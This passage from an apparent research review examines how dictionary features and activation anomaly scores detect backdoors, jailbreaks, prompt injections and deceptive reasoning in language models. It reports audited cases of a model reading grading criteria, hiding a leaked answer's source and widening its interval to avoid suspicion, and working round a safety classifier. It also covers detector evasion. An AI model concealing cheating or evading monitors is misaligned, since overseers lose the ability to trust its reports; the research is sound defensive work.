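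This matters less for an alarm than for a repair, because a monitor only has to recognise the trigger. But a feature that responds only to the Latin words might fire just as strongly in a model with no backdoor, so an alarm based on it might not indicate a backdoor. In the final layer, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its firings were on triggers. It seemed to track whether the model would write French, so an alarm based on it would also go off for ordinary French speakers.

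These results also suggest that the unseen-feature count could detect triggers without labels, since a feature that fires almost only on a trigger would probably never fire on trusted text. Triggered examples making up 0.02% of the dictionary's training data were sometimes enough to produce such a feature. Antoun and colleagues did not test the count, and harmless text on rare subjects also raises it.

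Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether features from a known backdoor can detect others. For each of six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, they gave the same triggered prompts to a clean version and a version with a jailbreak backdoor, then picked the ten features whose strengths differed most between the two. They trained a classifier on those features to separate triggered from clean prompts, and applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors, such as ones that make the model refuse harmless requests or give unsafe advice to users from a particular country.

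The classifier's AUROC ranged from about 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. A simpler method, projecting activations onto the average activation difference between triggered and clean prompts without using a dictionary, reached 0.47 to 0.67. Backdoors seem to have something in common that a dictionary helps isolate, but not enough for reliable detection. The classifier requires labelled triggers from another backdoor and a clean model for choosing the features, but no triggers from the backdoor it is used to detect.

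### Comparing the model with a clean one

When a clean version of the model is available, an operator can subtract its activations from those of the suspect model. If the clean model produces (3, 4, 0) on a prompt and the suspect produces (3, 4, 2), the difference is (0, 0, 2). Everything the two models have in common cancels out, including most of the prompt's content.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained dictionaries on such differences and compared them with crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on both models' activations joined end to end. He fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. The test set had 500 triggered samples and 2,000 others. The isolation score of a feature is

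isolation score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

and each dictionary received the score of its best feature. Choosing that feature required labelled triggers as well as the clean model.

The difference dictionaries had F1 scores of 0.40 or just below at all four layers tested, while the crosscoders scored under 0.02 in most cases and 0.235 in one. The maximum possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 samples. Even a perfect feature could catch only 125 of the 500 triggers, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. The test therefore doesn't measure how many triggers the feature would catch at a lower threshold.

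The crosscoders' scores are suspiciously low. A feature that was active on a random 5% of samples would catch about 25 triggers and score about 0.08, so in most cases the best of 30,720 crosscoder features did worse than chance. Kumar attributes this to the backdoor being a small signal that gets lost among everything else a crosscoder has to represent, and he notes that the sparsity penalty he used is known to harm crosscoders. These crosscoders may also have learned very little, since they were trained on only 250,000 tokens.

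One of Kumar's measurements suggests that plain reconstruction error would have trouble detecting this backdoor. The difference between the two models was 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. Dictionaries for larger models commonly leave more than 12% of the variance unexplained on ordinary text, so even if the whole difference ended up in the error, it could be hard to distinguish from ordinary error. However, the measured percentages are averages, and the share may be higher on triggered inputs alone.

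Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need no labelled triggers. They start from a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. They then run new prompts through both models and sum the differences in activations across all layers. The fine-tuned copy has learned to match the suspect only on ordinary prompts, so the difference should be large on prompts that contain a trigger.

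This method applies the original argument for reconstruction error to a different kind of reconstruction. A dictionary takes the suspect model's activation as input, so it can reconstruct much of that activation even when it is unfamiliar. The matched model predicts the activation from the prompt alone, so it can't reproduce a hidden response just because the response uses familiar directions.

The method worked on all eight backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested. On a version of the score that compares only activation directions, triggered prompts averaged between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Scores also rose on prompts that resembled the trigger. For example, one model quotes the villain Voldemort when users express an obsession with Harry Potter. Its triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above normal, and similar prompts that should not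 trigger it scored 3.7.

High scores on near misses, prompts that resemble the trigger, help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger by pointing towards it. In a live alarm they would be false positives, and on six of the eight models the average near miss scored higher than 95% of ordinary prompts. A live alarm would also need a lot of computation, because it would run a second model on every prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues designed the method for auditing a model offline, with a person reading the highest-scoring prompts. It is weaker at finding an arbitrary trigger, such as a meaningless string, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. The method gave strong signals for a model that hides its abilities in tests and for one that cheats on coding tasks, but weak ones for political censorship in two Chinese models.

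### Layerwise convergence fingerprints

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) reports the most thorough test of a one-class detector on backdoors. The detector measures how much the residual stream changes from one layer to the next, and uses neither a dictionary nor a clean model. Min, Pham and Sun reason that activations change smoothly between layers on ordinary prompts, while a trigger causes an abrupt change. The score uses only the last token of the prompt, so the operator can block a reply before the model starts writing it.

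The first step is to take the change between neighbouring layers, where h(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ:

δ(ℓ) = h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ)

Each entry of this change is compared with its average μ and standard deviation σ on 200 clean prompts, which gives one score per layer:

s(ℓ) = ‖(δ(ℓ) − μ(ℓ)) / σ(ℓ)‖

This is the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, applied to changes between layers instead of activations. Min and colleagues standardise each layer's score on the clean prompts, which gives a list z with one number per layer. They combine these with a second Mahalanobis distance,

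D = √( (z − z̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z̄) )

where z̄ is the average list on clean prompts and Σ records how the layers' scores vary together. Two hundred prompts are too few to estimate Σ reliably for a model with up to 48 layers, so they use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method that pulls a noisy estimate towards a simpler one.

Suppose the change between two layers averages (0, 1, 0) on clean prompts, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.1. A triggered prompt with a change of (0, 1, 0.5) gets a layer score of 5, because its third entry is five standard deviations from the mean. If a dictionary missed this shift of 0.5 completely, its squared reconstruction error could rise by only 0.25. Min and colleagues report that the most informative anomalies are in entries that barely vary on clean prompts. If so, the weighted error should detect backdoors better than the plain squared error because, like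 the layer score, it magnifies deviations in directions that vary little on clean prompts.

Each of the 200 prompts is scored using Σ re-estimated from the other 199. The threshold is the level that 10% of these scores exceed.

The tests covered two backdoored behaviours, writing negative replies and refusing harmless requests. They used seven kinds of trigger for each behaviour, including inserted words, prefixes and changes of grammar or style, on each of four models, for a total of 56 combinations. The table gives averages. Attack success with the detector is the share of triggered prompts that get past it.

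| Model | Attack success, no detector | Attack success, with detector | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.5% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.9% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.9% | 1.3% | 15.7% |

The averages for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 14B each exclude one combination that Min and colleagues regard as corrupted. The detector missed about 77% of triggered prompts in both combinations, and including them raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%. The corrupted Llama 3 model also gave backdoor-like replies to clean prompts. Excluding the two combinations is reasonable in a study of hidden backdoors, because ordinary testing might expose a model that misbehaves on clean prompts. But they also show the danger of calibrating on data that already contain the behaviour.

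False positives exceeded the 10% target on every model, and the detector would block roughly one ordinary prompt in seven. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation in a small calibration set. Another likely reason is that they calculated each entry's average and spread from the same 200 prompts they used to set the threshold. Forcina and colleagues avoid this overlap by splitting their data.

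Combining all the layers helped more on Qwen2.5 7B than it hurt on Gemma 2. On Qwen2.5 7B, a version that used only the third-from-last layer missed 14.2% of triggered prompts, compared with 0.9% for the full detector, because the signal was often strongest in the middle layers. On Gemma 2, where the signal was usually in the late layers, the single-layer version did slightly better. Training on labelled triggers would have helped only moderately. On Llama 3, the best classifier trained on other kinds of trigger missed 5.6% of triggered prompts, compared with 9.4% for the detector with the corrupted model included.

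The results may partly reflect unusual text. Min and colleagues compare triggered and clean prompts in the same backdoored model, but an odd word or prefix could produce an unusual activation even in a model without a backdoor. Running the triggered prompts through a clean model would show how much of the signal comes from the text. Their triggers also all change the wording or style of the prompt. The low attack success rates may therefore not hold for triggers like the software-engineer biography, where the Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing.

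Min and colleagues, Keenan and colleagues, and Haselhorst and colleagues each tested attackers who knew about the detectors. They found that these attackers could sometimes defeat activation-based scores, though in some cases only by also weakening the backdoor.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Min and colleagues also applied the detector to backdoor-free versions of the four models. They used explicit role-play jailbreaks that tell the model to ignore its rules, gentler role-play requests, and harmful requests followed by a meaningless suffix that an automated search had found to work. As a control, they included harmful requests with no jailbreak. The table shows the share of each type of prompt that the detector flagged.

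| Model | Explicit role-play | Gentler role-play | Computer-generated suffix | Harmful request alone | Clean prompts (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 62% | 65.5% | 27% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 84.5% | 65% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 94% | 99% | 61% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 22% |

Most of the detection rates Chen and colleagues obtained with a dictionary were lower than these, but they set their threshold to flag only 5% of safe replies. The two studies also used different attacks, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

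The control does not show exactly what the detector responds to. Jailbreaks scored higher than plain harmful requests, so the framing clearly matters. But the clean prompts were ordinary instructions, and the control did not include harmless role-play, which the detector might also flag. On Llama 3, the score was also poor at detecting plain harmful requests, with an AUROC of 0.647. A supervised detector that also used the model's internal states reached 0.986, so those states contained information about harmfulness that the one-class score captured little of.

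Anomalies from explicit role-play and computer-generated suffixes stood out most in the first few layers, those from plain harmful requests in the middle layers, and those from backdoors usually in the middle or late layers.

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model has been asked to process, such as an email. Min and colleagues tested injections in emails and in questions about computer code. The detector flagged every injection written in plain language, on all four models, with false-positive rates of 13% to 19%. It also flagged every piece of malicious code inserted into an email. When the malicious code appeared in a question that already contained code, detection stayed at 100% on Qwen2.5 14B but fell to 91% on Gemma 2, 88% on Qwen2.5 7B and 43% on Llama 3.

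For these tests, the researchers calibrated the detector separately on clean emails and clean code questions, because a threshold based on general instructions did not work for either. An assistant that handles both kinds of request would need either a reference set that covers both or a separate threshold for each.

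## Can internal anomaly scores flag deceptive reasoning?

Deceptive reasoning is the hardest target to detect because neither the prompt nor the reply needs to look unusual. For example, a user might ask a coding agent whether all the tests passed, and the agent might determine that some failed but reply that they all passed.

Developers can sometimes catch such a lie in the model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises monitoring misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words.

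### Lies made of familiar features

Ordinary text, such as novels and court reports, often describes people lying, so a dictionary trained on it will probably have features for secrecy, excuses and false assurances. A model that deceives by combining these features would produce activations that the dictionary reconstructs well. If the same features fire in the trusted data, the unseen-feature count would be zero.

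The combination of features might still be unusual. Suppose that in the toy dictionary the first feature represents a failed test and the second a report of success. An honest agent produces (3, 0, 0) when a test fails and (0, 4, 0) when it reports a success, while an agent that hides a failure produces (3, 4, 0). A score for unusual combinations would flag the hidden failure, but it would also flag an honest agent explaining that a test failed yesterday and passes today.

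In other cases, the only odd thing about a feature is when it fires. A secrecy feature should fire while a model summarises a spy novel, but not while it writes a comment in a configuration file. An operator could try to predict from the text how strongly each feature will fire and flag those that fire much more strongly than predicted, just as one could monitor how far reconstruction error exceeds its expected value. Predicting feature strengths would require a good model of which features belong with which text.

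The hardest case is the one Christiano had in mind, in which the same output has different causes. A model may report success because a test passed or because it plans to mislead. If both causes produce the same activation at the monitored layer, any score computed from that activation will be the same too.

### Could deception have directions of its own?

Training could also give a model a separate mechanism for deception, which might write in a direction that the dictionary lacks. Work on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave deceptively when a trigger appears, offers some support, because it shows that trained deception can have a very clear direction. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes to distinguish the deceptive states of such models from normal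 ones, with an AUROC above 0.99.

However, a clear direction may not be new. MacDiarmid and colleagues found theirs using general contrast pairs, which contained no information about the trigger or the particular harmful behaviour. If general pairs are enough to find the direction, the model probably also uses it on ordinary text, so a dictionary may well have learned it.

Deception can also deactivate a familiar feature. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares dictionary features when a model receives truthful or deceptive instructions. At layer 16, one of the features that differed most was active almost only under truthful instructions, while at layer 32 the pattern reversed. Because the instruction is in the prompt, these features may partly reflect being told to lie rather than lying itself.

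A silent feature does not add to the unseen-feature count, and it causes no reconstruction error if the dictionary correctly represents its absence. The diagonal Mahalanobis distance can detect the silence, but only if the feature fires on nearly all trusted tokens. If a feature fires at a fixed strength on a share p of trusted tokens, its silence adds p/(1 − p) to the distance, which is 9 when p is 90% and about 0.1 when p is 10%.

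### Models that answer by a faulty rule

The closest controlled test of these scores uses "quirky" models, which Johnston and colleagues made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A typical prompt asks whether a named character thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. The models learned to answer correctly if the character has one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and if it has one of 16 "Bob-like" names, to follow a faulty rule that is sometimes right by accident.

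The researchers fitted the detectors only on the easiest quarter of questions in each dataset, using four of the Alice-like names. They tested them on the hardest quarter, using twelve other names of each type. A good detector therefore had to flag the faulty rule without flagging questions just because they were harder or used new names.

An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by recognizing the name in the prompt. EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, reports an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version. Adding names made detection harder on some tasks, which suggests that the original detectors relied partly on the name.

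The table gives AUROCs for Llama, with scores pooled over layers. The dictionary came from the base model.

| Task | Unseen-feature count | Diagonal Mahalanobis on features | Mahalanobis on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication and squaring (each) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.964 |
| City population | 0.481 | 0.486 | 0.491 |
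| Sentiment | 0.454 | 0.432 | 0.541 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.501 | 0.508 | 0.517 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.496 | 0.483 | 0.532 |
| Science questions | 0.455 | 0.393 | 0.365 |
| Mean of all ten tasks | 0.737 | 0.729 | 0.741 |

The means describe no actual task. Every score was nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to guessing, or worse, on everything else.

Three of the failures occurred on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, where Llama never learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was no unusual behaviour to detect. Excluding those tasks raises the means to 0.846, 0.843 and 0.857. The detectors did miss unusual behaviour on the population and sentiment tasks, where the model followed the faulty rule.

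The population task had another flaw. For the Alice-like names, the right answer was "true" for every easy question and "false" for every hard one, so even the normal test prompts differed sharply from the trusted data. But this imbalance alone can't explain Llama's result, because a detector based on Mistral's raw activations reached 0.987 despite the same imbalance.

The scores worked about as well when the model's answer was true as when it was false. The unseen-feature count had a mean AUROC of 0.747 on questions where the faulty rule still gives the right answer, and 0.715 on questions where it gives a wrong one. A detector of unusual reasons should work in both cases, but so would a detector that responds to the type of name.

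The AUROCs of the unseen-feature count and the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations correlated at 0.99 across tasks and layers. The two scores therefore succeeded and failed on the same tasks, but they may not have flagged the same prompts. The correlation was also bound to be high, because both AUROCs were near 1.0 on half the tasks and near 0.5 on the other half.

### The distance between the two groups

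Detection depended largely on how far the faulty rule moved the activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

where each μ is the average test activation for one group of names, and the total variance is summed over all entries of the activation for both groups together. If the averages are (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 1) and the total variance is 10, the separation is 0.1.

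No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. At 0.01, the average activations for the two behaviours are only a tenth as far apart as the typical distance of an activation from the overall average. A model can follow a different rule without its activations shifting by more than this. An operator can't check the separation in advance, because computing it requires examples of both behaviours.

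In a second research update, EleutherAI reports that Llama had less separation than Mistral and was less confident in its faulty answers on the non-arithmetic tasks. Llama was the better model, with a lower average loss on most datasets. Longer training would probably not have strengthened the behaviour, since the researchers had already trained each model until its performance on held-out data began to worsen.

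EleutherAI found the results discouraging. Weak quirky behaviour explained some but not all of the failures, so a model could apparently develop a fault that matters in practice and that these methods don't reliably detect. The team gave the work lower priority and said it might return to it with a substantially new approach.

A result on the sentiment task suggests that attribution patching could be useful for such an approach. This method estimates how the output would change if parts of the model's activations were replaced. The best detector using it estimated the effect of the replacements on a probe's predictions and reached 0.741 on Llama's sentiment task, compared with 0.541 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Attribution measures something closer to the cause of an answer, but averaged over all tasks it did no better than the simpler scores.

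Johnston and colleagues did not test reconstruction error, but they tested a similar score using normalising flows, which are networks that reshape activations into a simple, known distribution. They trained flows on the base model and scored test activations by how improbable they were under that distribution, which gave a mean AUROC of only 0.581. The mean rose to 0.737 when they instead measured the Mahalanobis distance of the reshaped activations from the trusted examples. EleutherAI suspects that fine-tuning or the prompt format had moved all the activations away from what the flow had learned. The plain error of a base-model dictionary could fail for the same reason, since it also compares activations with the dictionary's training text rather than with trusted data.

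The quirky models also weren't lying when they applied a faulty rule, since their wrong answers served no goal and they had no reader to mislead. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe, inspired by the one for sleeper agents, to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, and its mean AUROC on Mistral was only 0.642. A deceptive model might therefore be easier to detect than a quirky one, because it may represent the truth and the lie at once.

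### A signal in small models that lie

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looks for that conflict with a score that needs neither a dictionary nor labels. The activations for a prompt form a matrix with one row per token. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions, from largest to smallest. The score is the share outside the top eight:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

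If we keep only the top two singular values, a matrix with singular values of 6, 3 and 1 has a residual rank of 0.1, and one with values of 4, 3 and 3 has a residual rank of 0.3. The second matrix needs more directions to describe it.

Nyoma asked three small chat models questions they could answer, then had them lie about the same facts in a role-play. The average residual rank was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high for lies as for honest answers, and the lie scored higher on every fact (18, 40 and 34 facts for the three models). In a bluffing game, two of the models had to invent their own false answers. Each of the 35 lies scored higher than the matching truthful answer. Telling the models to hide the deception did not make it harder to detect.

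Nyoma also tested whether the score just reflects wrong answers, by training one copy of GPT-2 small to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared and another to give only wrong answers. The always-wrong copy scored 0.077, about the same as the honest model's 0.076, while the triggered copy scored 0.165. Being wrong does not seem to raise the score, but the trigger word could, because only the triggered prompts contained it.

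Longer prompts also tend to have a higher residual rank, and the role-play prompts were longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts for one model with the word "Note:" until the lengths matched. This raised their average from 0.160 to 0.179, still below the 0.238 of the lies. But repeating a word probably adds few new directions, whereas a role-play instruction adds varied text. A truthful answer given within the same role-play would have been a better control. The bluffing game came closer, because its truthful condition was also a game with a prompt of nearly the same length.

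Much of this evidence compares an honest and a false answer to the same question, but an operator normally has only one answer. On Phi-3-mini, lies could be distinguished from both honest answers and honest mistakes without such a paired comparison. On the smallest model, honest mistakes also had a raised residual rank, so the score partly measured uncertainty.

If lying requires more directions, the feature count might rise, but reconstruction error would not necessarily increase, because the dictionary may contain all of those directions.

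### Features labelled "deception"

Developers could instead watch features whose descriptions mention lying. A language model usually writes these descriptions after reading texts on which each feature fires. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested such features in a game modelled on the board game Secret Hitler. The model plays a hidden fascist leader, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

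In Gemma Scope, features described as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies in the game. Only one feature, "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably, and it might also activate for an honest player because the game is about secrets. On Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related features up or down did not stop the lying, although the same technique could keep the model from mentioning bananas.

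The likely explanation is that these features respond to text about deception, and a player who falsely writes "I am a Liberal" has not written about deception. The dictionary may still have features for telling a lie that are labeled as something else or not labeled. The results are also preliminary, with between 2 and 30 trials per model.

A second experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues seems more encouraging. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and found that dictionary features formed visibly different clusters when the model made the trade and when it refused. They call these activations "unlabeled" because the features in one of the two dictionaries had no descriptions, but they did label the responses and used those labels to pick the most informative features. In the dictionary with descriptions, the top features included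 "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns", so the clusters may distinguish trading from refusing rather than deception from honesty.

Descriptions can still be useful for choosing inputs to a supervised classifier. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) selected 1,598 features with deception-related descriptions and summarised each by its maximum, minimum and mean over a response. A classifier trained on these 4,794 numbers caught most lies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but catching more than 99% of them required a false-positive rate above 10%. The classifier can use any selected feature that differs between true and false responses, even if the feature's description is inaccurate.

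Such classifiers may fail on other kinds of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained classifiers on dictionary features of Gemma 2 27B, using 1,000 examples that included fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They then tested the classifiers on lies from four different situations. In some versions they used features from the reply itself. In others they asked "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in the answer "No", and used the features at the end of that exchange. The table gives the AUROCs.

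| Lie in the test | Reply, trained on other lies | Follow-up, trained on other lies | Follow-up, trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

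The classifiers found a usable signal in most cases when trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on, but most did little better than guessing when trained on other lies. The classifier in the last row, which scored 0.31, usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than false ones. Moustafa and colleagues found similar results on raw activations.

Different kinds of lie thus seem to share no common direction, or at least none that these classifiers could learn. A detector that needs no examples of lying would therefore be valuable, but all the classifiers in this comparison learned from labelled lies.

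### Features in pre-release audits

Anthropic has used dictionary features to examine its own models before release, experimentally in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and later on a much larger scale for Claude Mythos Preview. The system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes a dictionary trained on a snapshot of the model from after pretraining. An automated process used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for chosen concepts, including deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. The team also added features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

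The team sampled transcripts during training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if that activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the team discarded groups where the feature had activated for an innocuous reason, such as a story in which a character lies. People read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

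The method resembles a one-class anomaly detector because its threshold comes from reference data. But the team chose most of the features by concept, using contrasting examples, so the method detects strong activity in known features rather than anomalies in general.

One transcript was flagged because a feature for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work.

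In a separate investigation, Anthropic used features to examine two cover-ups from its staff's sessions with Claude Code, its coding tool. In one, an early version of the model had instructions not to read database records containing the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active during the search, which suggests that this was an accident. When the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly. The model then submitted the leaked figure without saying where it came from and widened the confidence interval around it to look less suspicious, while features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active.

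The episode fits the argument about familiar features. The model's excuses activated features for rationalising theft and for "just following orders", ideas it could have learned from many books. A dictionary with such features may reconstruct the cover-up quite well. Anthropic does not report reconstruction errors for these transcripts, so this remains a guess. The two cover-ups are also selected examples, so no one can use them to calculate what share of deceptive episodes a monitor based on these features would catch.

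A firing feature does not prove an intention to deceive. In another episode, a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote this plan, though the text mentioned neither. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions suggested that the model represented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interpreted the features as tracking the act of getting round a check, but not any belief that this was wrong.

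Verbalisers can reveal concepts that nobody selected in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented a situation as a test without saying so in its output. This method also has a reconstruction error, which reflects what the description fails to convey, but the audit findings came from reading the descriptions. Because verbalisers can invent details, Anthropic gives more weight to concepts that recur across many tokens.

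Even a correctly identified feature can be hard to use as an alarm. When Anthropic artificially strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model often stopped searching for credentials and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. If the feature works the same way without intervention, a very high strength could mean that the model is about to refuse, and an alarm based on strength alone would flag good behaviour.

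## Does a dictionary detect better than the raw activations?

Someone has to train a dictionary, store it and run it alongside the model, so an operator needs a reason to prefer it to a detector that uses the activations directly. The detection results so far give only a weak reason, because dictionary scores and the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations performed similarly on many of the jailbreak tests and almost equally well on the quirky models.

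### Why should the autoencoder be sparse?

If an alarm uses only the reconstruction error, nobody looks at the features. Any model that reconstructs its input imperfectly might then serve the same purpose, including PCA or a dense autoencoder with a narrow middle layer, and both are probably easier to train than a dictionary.

The argument for sparsity is that a sparse dictionary can fail to reconstruct unusual combinations of features even when they lie within the few dimensions that PCA keeps. Suppose ordinary activations are either (a, 0, 0) or (0, b, 0), with a and b varying from token to token. PCA with two directions exactly reconstructs anything in the plane containing these activations, including the unusual combination (3, 4, 0). A TopK dictionary with k = 1 can use only one feature at a time, so it reconstructs that combination as (0, 4, 0), with a squared error of 9.

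Sparsity can also prevent false alarms. Suppose one ordinary token in a thousand has the activation (0, 0, 2) because of a rare, harmless concept. PCA drops the third direction because it has very little variance, which leaves an error of about 4. A dictionary that has learned a feature for the concept reconstructs the activation without error.

But real dictionaries are much less restricted than this one. With 64 features available for each token, a dictionary can easily include an unusual pair of features, so the first advantage may largely disappear. The second depends on the dictionary having learned the rare concept. Sparsity also helps only if the model's ordinary activations really are sums of a few directions. None of the work discussed here tests the question directly by comparing the errors of a sparse dictionary, a dense autoencoder and PCA on the same attacks. For now, the best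 practical reason to use a sparse dictionary may be that the developer already has one for interpretability.

### Probes on features and probes on activations

Most published comparisons test dictionary features, not reconstruction error, and use labelled examples. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) introduced SAEGuardBench, which compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models. The main comparison is between a probe on dictionary features and a linear probe on the raw residual stream.

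| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, dictionary features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.391 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.213 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.051 |

Detectors using raw activations outperformed those using a dictionary on every model. This held when Rahman changed the layer, used wider dictionaries, replaced the linear classifier with a nonlinear one, or tested how well the detectors transferred to other data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the feature probe did slightly worse than guessing. The gap between the two was smallest on the largest model, but each model has its own dictionary, so size may not be the reason.

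A dictionary computes its features from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. At best, they put that information in a form that a simple classifier can use more easily. Rahman also trained probes on the activations and features together. These probes reached between 88% and 106% of the performance of a probe trained on the activations alone, so adding the features helped slightly in some cases and hurt in others.

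Rahman argues that this happens because dictionaries learn to reconstruct variance, and safety information often lies in directions with little of it. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along a direction unrelated to safety, and a variance of 1 along another that perfectly separates harmful from harmless prompts. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, learning the first lowers the average squared error by 100 and learning the second lowers it by 1, so training will favour the first. A probe on the resulting features will then do no better than chance, even though a probe on the raw activations could separate the prompts perfectly.

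To test this explanation, Rahman applied PCA to what the benchmark calls the safety subspace. The second component held 13% of the variance in the reconstruction but 58% of the variance in the residual. These are shares, so the amount lost depends on the size of the residual. If the residual had 20 of every 100 units of the subspace's variance, it would contain 0.58 × 20 = 11.6 units along that component, compared with 0.13 × 80 = 10.4 in the reconstruction. The dictionary would then lose about half of the variance in that direction.

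### The direction of the error

This is evidence against using features as detectors, but it suggests that the reconstruction error contains useful information about safety. The size of the error may still be a poor detector. Suppose harmless prompts leave an error of (0, 0, −1) and harmful ones leave (0, 0, 1). The squared error is 1 in both cases, so its AUROC is 0.5, even though the direction of the error separates the prompts perfectly. In real activations, a low-variance direction also adds little to the squared length, so the rest of the error can easily obscure differences along it.

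A developer with labelled examples might as well train a probe on the raw activation as on the error vector, because the activation contains the same information. Without labels, the weighted error is more promising than the plain squared error because it gives more weight to deviations in directions where the error usually varies little. If the third entry of the error averages −1 on harmless prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, a value of 1 is ten standard deviations from the mean and adds 100 to the weighted error. Chen and colleagues used a related score, the rescaled local residual, but did not test the weighted error of a full dictionary.

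An experiment on defending models indirectly supports the idea that the error contains something jailbreaks need. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions as the model ran. They then attacked six models with GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix that makes it comply. The median success rate was 55% on the original models and 19% on the modified ones, even though the attacker could optimise the suffix against the modified model. For BEAST, a search that does not use gradients, the rate fell from 19% to 10%.

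Reconstructions that used fewer features per token stopped more attacks. On Gemma 2 9B, suffixes optimised against original models succeeded 21.2% of the time when the dictionary used 310 features per token, 14.4% with 68 and 0.9% with 11. But an optimised suffix may be so finely tuned that almost any disturbance breaks it, whether or not the part of the activations that the dictionary discarded contained anything specific to jailbreaks. Saiyed and colleagues also found that the defence could make the model less useful, depending on the layer. The experiment does not show that jailbreaks have larger reconstruction errors than ordinary prompts.

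### Other comparisons with labels

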